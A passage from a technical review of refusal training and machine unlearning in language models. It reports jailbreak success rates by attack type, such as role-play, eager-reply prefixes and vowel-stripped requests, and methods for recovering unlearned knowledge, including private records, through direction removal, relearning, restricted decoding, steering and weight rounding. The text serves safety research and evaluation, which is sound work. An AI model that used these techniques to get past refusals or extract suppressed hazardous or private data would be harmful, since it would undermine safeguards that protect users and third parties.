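Nguyen and colleagues found that refusal directions differed between training methods. They also compared which components produced the refusals and which attacks worked. They used ordinary SFT, reasoning-augmented SFT, and a preference method called odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). In reasoning-augmented SFT, each response follows an explanation, written by GPT-4o, of whether the request is safe. ORPO combines SFT on the preferred response with a penalty that raises the odds of that response relative to the dispreferred one, and it needs no reference model.

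The two SFT methods used the same 16,000 ordinary requests and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so the researchers built a different set of 11,179 prompts for it, drawn from the same source as the safety prompts. The two SFT methods can therefore be compared much more cleanly with each other than with ORPO.

The first two columns of numbers give attack success rates on WildJailbreak's disguised requests and on StrongREJECT, which combined direct requests with six types of attack. The last column gives false refusals.

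| Model and training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, before | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
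| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO gave the lowest attack success rates, though this may be partly because it used different data. Compared with ordinary SFT, reasoning reduced false refusals in every model and almost eliminated them in Gemma.

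In all three models, the refusal directions produced by SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one produced by SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the direction was strongest in the middle layers after SFT or ORPO, but after SFT with reasoning it grew gradually through the network. In Gemma, however, the direction was strongest in the late layers after ORPO.

Timing may explain part of the difference. After training with reasoning, Gemma and Qwen wrote an explanation before every reply, so at the end of a prompt they were not yet about to refuse. But Llama often refused direct harmful requests without writing an explanation first, and its direction differed in the same way, so timing probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

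Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching to find the components responsible for refusal. They ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced one component's activation with its activation on a harmless prompt, and measured how far the model shifted from refusing to complying. An effect of 1 means a complete shift and 0 means none. A negative effect means the replacement strengthened the refusal, so the component's original activation had been weakening it.

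The models disagreed considerably:

- In Llama, the largest effect after SFT came from a single attention head in layer 30, at −0.33. After SFT with reasoning it came from the MLP in layer 31, at 0.90, and after ORPO it was spread across several MLPs.
- In Gemma, all the tested components had similar effects after SFT and ORPO, between 0.24 and 0.47. After SFT with reasoning, a few MLPs had much larger effects than the attention heads.
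- In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects after all three methods.

The researchers examined individual components only in the five layers with the largest effects, which were near the end of the network, so this analysis doesn't show that refusal is only a late change. They also added the refusal direction to Gemma's activations after training with reasoning. Adding it at layers 22 to 26 of 42 lowered the attack success rate from 36.0% to 17.2%, while adding it at later layers, where patching had the most effect, lowered the rate only from 38.0% to 32.8%. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the earlier layers as recognizing a harmful request and the later ones as carrying out the refusal. In Zong and colleagues' transplants, the last five layers produced few refusals, which fits this interpretation.

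In Qwen, adding the direction at the earlier layers also reduced attack success more, but it cut MMLU accuracy from 59.0% to 30.0%, so some of the reduction in attack success probably came from damage to the model's general abilities.

### Which attacks worked

In the StrongREJECT test, which had 60 prompts for each type of attack, Llama after SFT was most vulnerable to attacks that changed how a request was framed. Role-play succeeded 65% of the time, and an instruction to begin with an eager reply succeeded 56.7%. SFT with reasoning reduced these rates to roughly 10–17%, and ORPO blocked nearly all the attacks. Gemma showed a similar pattern.

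Qwen resisted those attacks after every kind of training, but it was more vulnerable to requests written in a simple code or with the vowels removed. Even after ORPO, 18.3% of the requests without vowels succeeded.

Nguyen and colleagues think reframed requests get past refusals more easily when those refusals depend on attention heads, which they consider more sensitive to wording. Their results for Gemma fit this explanation poorly. Its refusals were spread almost evenly across components after both SFT and ORPO, yet attacks succeeded 31.0% of the time after one method and never after the other.

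Qwen's weakness may also have little to do with the refusal training, because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses was largely in place before that training began. At that point, coded requests and requests without vowels each succeeded more than 70% of the time. The overall rate was 33.3%, so the other types must have averaged less than 20%.

### "I don't know" and "I won't"

Unlearning often uses "I don't know" as its refusal target, so it matters whether this kind of refusal relies on the same internal signal as a safety refusal. Son and colleagues found similar directions for the two kinds of refusal, then tested further for a shared signal using simple classifiers called probes.

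One probe was trained to separate the activations of prompts refused for safety from those of matched harmless prompts. It also separated prompts refused for lack of knowledge from matched answerable prompts, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A second probe, trained on the knowledge refusals, was about 95% accurate on that kind of refusal but only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The second probe had probably learned cues for unfamiliar or invented names, which are of little use for recognizing harm.

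Son and colleagues also split each refusal's direction into a shared part and a part specific to its kind. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. This length follows from the cosine similarity they had already measured, so it isn't additional evidence. Two completely unrelated directions would have a shared part of length 0.71 by the same method.

They also studied the late layers with the logit lens, which treats an internal vector as if it came from the last layer and shows which tokens it would make more likely. The shared direction favored words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between knowledge and safety refusals favored words such as "presently" on the knowledge side, and "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side. Adding the parts specific to each kind of refusal to a model's activations correspondingly changed the reasons it gave for refusing.

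They conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. If that also holds for rejection tuning, training a model to say "I don't know" about Angelina Miller could mostly strengthen a general refusal signal and change only the reason the model gives. This is a guess, since the study didn't train any model to unlearn a known fact.

### Stored knowledge after unlearning

Hong and colleagues (2024) restored the original value vectors in an unlearned model and recovered almost none of the unlearned knowledge. This alone is weak evidence that unlearning had left the value vectors intact, because a vector with a coefficient near zero contributes almost nothing, whatever it contains. The better evidence is that restoring the coefficients made the unlearned model's own value vectors work again.

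The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and OLMo-7B, and the concepts included Harry Potter and the Olympic Games. The researchers used two unlearning methods, DPO and gradient difference, which is gradient ascent with an added term that keeps the model close to the original on other text.

Restoring the attention outputs also seemed to help, closing more than 30% of the gap between the unlearned and original models in one case and more than 40% in the other. But later MLP blocks take those outputs as input, so restoring attention also changes later coefficients. When the researchers held the coefficients at their unlearned values, restoring attention closed only about 8% of the gap in Llama and 20% in OLMo. Restoring only the coefficients in the last three layers still closed most of the gap, so unlearning acted mainly through those coefficients.

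With four unlearning methods, including DPO and NPO, the more a model's answers about the target concept changed, the more its answers to unrelated questions changed too. Change was measured by overlap in wording with the original answers, so some of the unrelated answers may have been reworded but still correct.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found a similar pattern when they trained four models to avoid toxic language. DPO hardly changed the value vectors, whose cosine similarity to their original versions was 0.99. Most of the drop in toxicity came from small shifts in the activations of neurons throughout the network, rather than from the few neurons promoting toxic words that an earlier explanation had credited. When the researchers gave only the 256 most toxic neurons their post-training activations, they reproduced just 2.5% to 24% of DPO's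 effect. The models learned to continue text less offensively rather than to refuse, but this is further evidence that DPO can change behavior a great deal while leaving the stored content almost untouched.

### How deep different targets reach

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) turned this approach into a score for comparing unlearning methods. They copy the activations of an unlearned model, one layer at a time, into the original model, which still encodes the fact. The original model can still predict the fact if those activations contain it, but otherwise gives it a lower probability. Repeating the test with a model trained without the forget set shows how far that probability should fall.

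At layer l, let Δ_l be the fall in log-probability with the unlearned model's activations, and let D_l be the fall with those of the model that never saw the fact. The score is

Σ_l D_l · clip(Δ_l / D_l, 0, 1) / Σ_l D_l

where clip limits the ratio to between 0 and 1, and the sums skip layers where D_l is negligible. A score of 0 means that the fact is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as if the model had never seen it.

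For example, one model was trained with DPO to unlearn that an invented author wrote historical fiction. At layer 13, D_l was 1.30 and Δ_l was 0.30, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.21, so most of the fact was still in the model. The logit lens gave a score of 0.80 for the same fact because training had changed the activations into a form that the logit lens could not decode.

The researchers applied eight methods to a Llama model with one billion parameters that had learned about TOFU's invented authors. These are the scores for six of them, at the settings that gave each method the best overall balance of forgetting, privacy and general ability:

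| Method | Replacement text | Old answer in the loss | Depth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | "I don't know" | No | 0.25 |
| Gradient difference | None | Yes | 0.52 |
| NPO | None | Yes | 0.62 |
| DPO | "I don't know" | Yes | 0.69 |
| SimNPO | None | Yes | 0.74 |
| AltPO | Plausible wrong answers | Yes | 0.82 |

Rejection tuning, the only method here that never trains on the old answer, scored far below the rest. Its score didn't exceed 0.25 at any setting, while a model that had never seen half of the forget set scored 0.50. DPO also teaches the model to say "I don't know" but scored much higher, so the refusal text alone doesn't determine how deep the change goes.

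The replacement text may still matter. AltPO, which trains the model to give a plausible wrong answer instead of the old one, scored higher than DPO with "I don't know" as the replacement. A wrong answer can share most of the old answer's wording, so training acts directly at the point where the fact would appear. But the training settings mattered about as much. A higher learning rate alone raised NPO's score by 0.20, to about AltPO's level.

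A high score could mean either that the fact was cleanly removed or that the activations were damaged, since both would stop the original model from predicting the fact.

Rejection tuning also affected some questions far more than others. In one model, the score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for all other kinds, including those about names and book titles. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" negates "yes" but does not negate a name.

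A simpler explanation is where the fact appears in the answer. The answer to a yes-or-no question usually begins with "Yes", so the fact is in the first token, where rejection tuning teaches the model to write "I" instead. A name or a year usually comes later in the answer, where rejection tuning doesn't train the model.

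## Whether the suppressed knowledge can be recovered

Measurements of models' internals suggest that rejection tuning leaves much of the original knowledge in place. Researchers have tested this more directly by trying to recover the old answers, either by reading them from answer probabilities or by changing the model's activations, training it further or rounding its weights to lower precision. The unlearned knowledge often came back, but results conflict on whether it returns more easily after refusal training than after gradient ascent or NPO.

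### Three tests and their false positives

A multiple-choice probe compares the probabilities that a model gives to the options and records the most probable option as the model's answer, however low its probability. Suppose a model gives "I", the start of a refusal, a probability of 0.99, and gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001. The model would refuse in conversation, but the probe would record A. The probe can therefore measure how a model ranks the options even when the model would refuse to answer.

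The probe can also overestimate what a model knows. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy on average, and a model that knows some general biology can do better by ruling out implausible answers. It also gives full marks to a model that ranks the right letter first but writes only gibberish.

The second test removes a direction from the model's activations while it runs. This can be the refusal direction, or the difference between the unlearned and original models' average activations on prompts about the forgotten subject. A single averaged vector can't hold the answers to hundreds of different questions, so if accuracy rises after its removal, most of the knowledge must come from the weights. But researchers usually try many layers and report the best result, which favors lucky settings. Removing random directions of the same kind is a useful control.

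Relearning results can be misleading if the new training data contains or implies the forgotten answers, or if the training repairs a damaged model's general ability to answer questions. To rule these out, researchers can train on an unrelated subject, track scores on a general benchmark such as MMLU, and give the same training to a model that never saw the forgotten data.

### Six unlearned versions of one model

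A study posted on LessWrong in 2026 applied all three tests to six checkpoints (saved versions) of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had trained to forget the hazardous biology covered by WMDP-Bio and then released. One was trained with RMU, which scrambles the activations for unwanted text, one with NPO, and one with gradient difference (GradDiff), which is gradient ascent with a retain loss. A fourth was trained with IDK-AP, which teaches the model to say that it doesn't know and uses a second loss to preserve its ordinary answers. Of the six methods, IDK-AP is the closest to rejection tuning. The last two were trained with ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU, which add a component meant to make the forgetting survive later fine-tuning.

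The study first tested whether refusal was hiding the knowledge. It estimated a refusal direction for each checkpoint and checked whether removing it stopped refusals on unseen AdvBench prompts. Only the ILU-RMU checkpoint passed, with refusals falling from 98% to 0%. Removing the direction did not improve its WMDP-Bio accuracy, and the 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. In this checkpoint, unlearning and safety refusal seem to work separately.

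That result is little evidence about refusal targets, because RMU doesn't use one. IDK-AP would have been the most interesting case, but it had no safety refusals left to remove, refusing 0% of the harmful prompts compared with 98% for the original model. It had apparently lost its other refusals when it was trained to say "I don't know" about biology. GradDiff and the two NPO checkpoints were too incoherent for the test.

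The study next tried removing the direction that separates each unlearned checkpoint from the original model, and then tried fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio. In the table, "gap closed" is the share of the lost accuracy that removing the direction restored at the best setting.

| Checkpoint | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | Gap closed by removing a direction | WMDP-Bio change after math training | MMLU before and after math training |
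|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 57% | +41.4 points | 62.5%, 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 61% | +23.8 | 65.3%, 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 64% | +22.5 | 54.6%, 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | None confirmed | +17.1 | 54.7%, 57.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | None confirmed | +27.7 | 24.9%, 54.7% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 19% | +5.2 | 47.3%, 41.1% |

School math contains no biology, so the training can't have taught the RMU checkpoint the answers. Yet its biology accuracy rose to 69.5%, close to the original model's, while its general accuracy fell slightly, which is strong evidence that the knowledge had been suppressed. Relearning can also produce false positives, as with GradDiff. Its MMLU score started at chance and more than doubled, so much of its gain in biology could come from a recovery of its general abilities.

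The NPO result is harder to interpret because the model wrote incoherent text whatever the input. Removing the direction closed more of the gap for this checkpoint than for any other, and removing random directions had no comparable effect. Information about the right answers was still affecting the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, but nobody could have got a usable explanation out of the model.

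IDK-AP, the model trained on refusals, gained least from the math training. It also recovered least from direction removal among the four checkpoints with a confirmed result. If recovery measured depth directly, IDK-AP would be the most deeply changed of those four. That would conflict with the low depth score that Lee and colleagues gave rejection tuning, and with the argument that a refusal changes only how an answer begins. IDK-AP's low starting score of 35.2% is also surprising, because a multiple-choice probe gives the model no way to refuse, and Gu and colleagues had found that refusal training alone left multiple-choice accuracy high.

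General damage may explain much of this. IDK-AP scored 47.3% on MMLU before the math training, compared with 65.3% for ILU-RMU, and IDK-AP's score fell another six points afterward. A model that has become worse at answering questions will score poorly on biology whether or not it has lost its biology knowledge, and neither test would repair the general damage. The study also used only one checkpoint per method, and these came from training runs of different strength. So the study is a counterexample to the claim that refusal targets always produce the shallowest change, but it can't show that they produce a deep change.

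### What counts as a recovered answer

The study also examined the text of a sample of answers that had become correct after direction removal in the RMU and ILU-RMU checkpoints, along with answers that had been correct all along.

| Sampled answers | Reasoning supports the answer | Text doesn't support the answer | Reasoning contradicts it or is incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40% | 23% | 37% |
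| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, newly correct | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Fewer than half of the newly correct answers had sound reasoning, so benchmark accuracy overstated the recovery. But even the answers that were correct throughout had sound reasoning only 60% to 63% of the time, which makes the newly correct ones look less suspicious. The original model's reasoning was contradictory in about 7% of cases, which implies that damage from unlearning caused much of the bad reasoning. The samples were small. An even smaller check after math training found a similar pattern.

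Whether a correct multiple-choice answer counts as recovery depends on why the knowledge was unlearned. A model that picks the right option on hazardous biology questions but can't explain anything is of little use to a wrongdoer. But if someone can read a person's insurance number from the model's probabilities, the number has leaked, even if the model can no longer write a sentence.

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) distinguishes removing knowledge from covering it with wrong or irrelevant information, which leaves the old answer open to probing. Its method uses multiple-choice probes in training, teaching the model to spread its probability evenly over the options of questions about a person. This targets the ranking of options that rejection tuning leaves in place, because a probe can't identify the old answer when every option is equally likely.

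### Why similar sentences bring back old answers

Relearning data need not share a subject with the forgotten material if school math can restore biology knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found a flaw in the comparison that had led earlier work to conclude that a shared subject was the main factor. The datasets had different sizes, so models trained for one pass through each received different numbers of updates. When models received equal training and were scored by their best result at any step, most of the advantage of a shared subject disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about the books.

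The researchers then tested sentence form as an explanation. They started with a Llama-2 chat model trained on TOFU's invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The test questions asked for authors' full names. One, for example, described an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, and the answer was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other contained questions about different authors' full names, worded almost identically to the test questions.

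To measure similarity of form, they counted the smallest number of single-character edits d that turns one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence)

The average similarity to the test set was 0.45 for the name questions about other authors and 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors.

In one comparison, after 47 steps of relearning, the model gave 70% of the forgotten names if it had trained on the similar sentences, and none if it had trained on sentences about the same authors. The second set included the names themselves, in sentences such as "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait". A relearning test can therefore fail completely while the model still has the knowledge, because the training data have the wrong form.

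Another experiment started with a model that had unlearned a passage on an enzyme by gradient ascent. The researchers trained it on a nonsense version of the passage, which kept the sentences but replaced the key terms, so that the enzymes became "caravans" belonging to a family of "stalactites". After about 24 steps, the model answered questions about the real enzyme nearly as well as before unlearning, although the nonsense can't have taught it the facts. A language model graded the answers for how well they addressed the question, so improved fluency may have contributed to the score.

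The likely reason is that unlearning mostly suppresses the wording around a fact. The words "The full name of the author is" recur in many of the forgotten answers, while each name appears in only a few. Gradient ascent therefore lowers the probability of the shared wording much more than that of the names. The ratio of the average loss on the wording to the average loss on the names rose steadily during unlearning. When the researchers supplied the wording up to the name, the model completed about 90% of the names.

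Supplying the start of an answer also recovered suppressed knowledge from the rejection-tuned model that Hu and colleagues tested. Unlike rejection tuning, gradient ascent trains the model at the point where the fact appears, but most of its effect is on the repeated phrasing.

The same study directly compared refusal targets with negative training. Models trained by SFT on "I don't know" or by DPO stopped giving the names sooner than models trained with gradient ascent or NPO. However, the refusal-trained models recovered almost completely within a few steps of relearning from the similar sentences. The gradient-ascent and NPO models also recovered some names, but consistently fewer.

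This reverses the ranking in the six-checkpoint study, and the difference in relearning data is a plausible explanation. Name questions with real answers train the model to begin with an answer where it had learned to begin with a refusal, so they can undo the crucial first token almost at once. School math problems have little in common with biology questions and might leave the refusal habit intact. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the six-checkpoint study measured multiple-choice accuracy, which a refusal habit alone should hardly affect. The general damage to IDK-AP remains important there. The TOFU comparison is cleaner because all four methods started from the same model and were tested with the same relearning data, though it covered only about ten names.

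Varying the wording of the forgotten questions made unlearning more durable. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each question in a different style, then repeated gradient ascent. The wording and the names lost probability at similar rates, and after 50 unlearning steps none of the names returned during relearning. When the model was given the start of the answer, recovery fell to 30% at step 25 and zero after that. Because the model forgot in fewer steps, it also kept more of its other knowledge. Its average score on retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 for the original questions, though both are poor. The reported results are for gradient ascent, so it isn't clear how much varied questions would help a refusal target.

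### A fixed string that resisted relearning

JensUn provides the best evidence that a fixed refusal string can accompany durable forgetting. It trains a model toward "No idea" with a loss that starts gently. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned Llama-3.2-3B models for 600 steps on one of two datasets. The first had 200 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as sports and geography. The second was the retain set, which had 400 questions about events related to the forgotten ones. For a model that had unlearned the Challenger disaster, for example, these events included other space missions.

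The table shows the share of forgotten facts that each model still gave in answer to at least one version of the question. All the models had 400 steps of unlearning except the original, which scored 76%.

| Method | Replacement text | After unlearning | After training on unrelated facts | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | None | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| RMU | None | 11% | 14% | 23% |
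| KL loss | "No idea" | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| JensUn | "No idea" | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The methods in the last two rows use the same refusal string, but the forgetting they produced differed greatly in durability. About as much suppressed knowledge was recovered after the KL baseline, which is close to rejection tuning with a fixed string, as after gradient difference, which uses no refusal text. So the string alone didn't determine how durable the forgetting was.

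JensUn resisted the harder test only after enough unlearning steps. After 200 steps, 0% of the facts remained, the same as with longer training, but training on the retain set brought back 23%. Doubling the unlearning steps reduced that to 3%. The same change barely affected the KL baseline, which was at 51% both times. Adding sharpness-aware minimization, a technique meant to make forgetting less sensitive to weight changes, didn't make NPO resist relearning either. An NPO model trained this way went from 15% to 58% after relearning, although the researchers had trouble getting the method to work on their dataset.

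The researchers also retrained the JensUn model on two of its five forgotten topics and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. In a separate test on the Salem witch trials, retraining on 10 of 20 forgotten questions recovered only one of the other ten.

A shortcut would have difficulty passing this test, because the new data train the model to answer the same kind of questions it had learned to refuse, similar to the data that undid the refusals in the TOFU study. The JensUn models had also trained on five paraphrases of each question, similar to the varied wording that helped gradient ascent. But the baselines trained on the same paraphrases and still recovered the suppressed knowledge, so variety can't be the main reason for the difference.

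The model hadn't simply become unwilling to answer, since only 4.2% of its replies to 4,000 versions of the retained questions were refusals or repeated fragments of a refusal. "No idea" never appeared in full. The rate was higher for questions close to some forgotten topics, at 9.0% for those related to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

These results still don't establish that the knowledge was erased. The forget tests are based on the model's written answers, so a model with a refusal habit strong enough to survive 600 steps would pass them. In a related run, the JensUn model still gave none of the facts when the first few letters of the answer were added to the question, which is evidence against the simplest kind of shortcut. A stronger check would compare the probability the model assigns to the right answer with those of plausible alternatives,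 because the model couldn't answer "No idea". The relearning tests covered one small model and five historical topics in English, and their ordinary baselines did not include NPO or standard rejection tuning.

### Reading private data from the probabilities

Hu and colleagues did examine the probabilities. Their invented records have exact answers in fixed formats, such as postcodes and years, so an auditor can ignore every token that doesn't fit the format. The table compares the errors of rejection-tuned models under ordinary questioning with their errors after the researchers supplied the start of the answer and restricted the options. An error of zero means full recovery.

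| Forgotten item | DeepSeek-7B, ordinary | DeepSeek-7B, restricted | Qwen3-8B, ordinary | Qwen3-8B, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Year of birth | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

A blind guess among eight blood types would have an error of 0.875, so the models' ordinary replies looked no better than chance. Restricted decoding then recovered the right type 90% of the time in DeepSeek and 60% in Qwen. The refusals ranged from "I'm not familiar with that topic" to an apology, so varied wording did not prevent recovery here.

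Gradient ascent can make the right digit the least likely of the ten, as it eventually did with "Paris" in the earlier example. The researchers therefore picked the least likely allowed token at each step. For postcodes, after gradient ascent with a KL retain loss, this method achieved about 97% recovery, measured by matching characters. When asked normally, the same model had answered with strings of digits, with an error of 100%.

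One invented person, Emma Harris, was born in 1980. When asked for the year, the rejection-tuned model output an apology and a statement that it didn't know, but its most likely plausible digits spelled 1980. The gradient-ascent model with the KL loss output a string of twos. Its most likely digits spelled 2075, and its least likely ones spelled 1980. Both models retained the year, but an auditor had to look at opposite ends of the ranking to find it.

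To check for false positives, the researchers trained DeepSeek on all the records except the forgotten ones and picked its least likely tokens in the same way. Its errors stayed the same for postcodes and insurance numbers and changed only slightly for the other two items, so restricting the format does not by itself produce the right answers.

This kind of recovery worked less well against NPO. Its error on years of birth was about 0.55, and choosing the most likely plausible digits lowered it only slightly. Hu and colleagues interpret the 0.55 as incomplete forgetting because gradient ascent reached higher errors. That comparison is a little unfair because guessing a year at random gives an error of about 0.5, and gradient ascent gets higher errors by writing things that aren't years. NPO produces plausible wrong years, which look much more like ignorance.

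Some information survived NPO. For postcodes, the researchers collected the model's most likely candidates and measured how close the best one was to the correct answer. With ten or more candidates, the best was closer than the best of an equal number of random postcodes. This shows that the model kept a trace of the old answer, though a much weaker one than after rejection tuning or gradient ascent. Settings that resisted recovery also often damaged the model's other answers, so resistance alone is not evidence of clean removal.

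A distinctive refusal can itself reveal which subject a developer suppressed, as Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) show in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*.

### Undoing a refusal across languages

A fact that a model refuses to give in one language may still be available in another. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and used DPO to train models to prefer "I don't know" to the old answers. A Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned the facts in English answered 93% of the English questions correctly. Unlearning in English lowered this accuracy by 90 points, but unlearning the same facts in German lowered it by only 17, so most of the knowledge was still available in English.

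Forgetting spread unevenly across languages. A model that had learned the facts in Turkish could answer only 11% of the questions in English, but unlearning in English still cut its Turkish score by 55 points. The English questions must have reached internal representations that the Turkish answers also used, even though the model could rarely give those answers in English. Comparisons of activations suggested that unlearning acted mainly in the later layers and left the early and middle ones largely unchanged.

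The researchers then tried to reverse the change with a steering vector, a direction they subtracted from the activations while the model answered. To keep the forgotten facts out of it, they trained a second model to unlearn a different group of authors and measured how that training had moved its average activations. If g is this direction at one layer, scaled to length 1, the intervention is

h ← h − α ‖h‖ g

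where h is the activation and α sets the strength. They applied it to three neighboring layers at a time.

The vector recovered about half of the lost English performance in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma-2-9B. Although it was estimated only from English questions, it also restored some answers in the other languages. Random vectors of the same size helped much less. The vector came from questions about other authors, so it can't have contained the answers. They must still have been in the weights, suppressed by a change common to many forgotten facts.

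These figures are upper bounds because the researchers tuned the vector's strength and the number of layers on the forgotten questions, which someone without the answers couldn't do. They also report the same pattern after gradient ascent and NPO, so a common suppression direction isn't specific to refusal targets. The contrast with IDK-AP, where removing a direction closed only 19% of the gap, is hard to interpret because the methods for finding and applying the direction differed and the TOFU models had only recently learned the facts.

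### Rounding the weights

Developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs faster and needs less memory. This is called quantization. The simplest version divides the range of a group of weights into equal steps of size Δ and rounds each weight w to the nearest one:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.7, then Δ is 0.1 with four bits. Suppose unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so the change disappears. With eight bits, Δ is about 0.006 and the two values stay distinct.

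Rounding can partly undo unlearning in real models too. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report that models trained to forget BBC news articles kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge on average, and about 54% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. The increase was smaller but still large in the individual scores for two methods, each with a KL retain loss.

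| Llama-2-7B | Forgotten news, full precision | Forgotten news, 4-bit | Retained news, full precision | Retained news, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.1 | 50.9 | 23.1 | 45.8 |
| NPO | 36.6 | 53.7 | 33.3 | 48.8 |

After rounding, both unlearned models scored almost as high on the forgotten articles as the rounded original did. They also recovered much of their lost performance on other news, so rounding reversed the effects of unlearning in general. But a general repair can't explain all of the recovery, because the retrained model scored only 36.0 on the forgotten articles, far below the two unlearned models.

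Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the shape of the loss. In their unlearned models, tiny changes to the weights sharply worsened forgetting but barely affected retained knowledge. They simulated rounding during training for a small share of sensitive weights and updated only the layers most important for forgetting. With these changes, the gradient-ascent model's 4-bit score on forgotten news fell from 50.9 to 33.0, below the retrained model's score.

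Rounding recovered much less in other settings. Hu and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding alone left the year-of-birth error at 0.85 in a model trained with gradient ascent and a KL loss, while choosing the least likely digits at full precision lowered it to 0.07. Singh and colleagues' 400-step JensUn model gave none of the forgotten facts when rounded to eight or four bits. The JensUn result again concerns written answers, and none of these quantization tests included standard rejection tuning.
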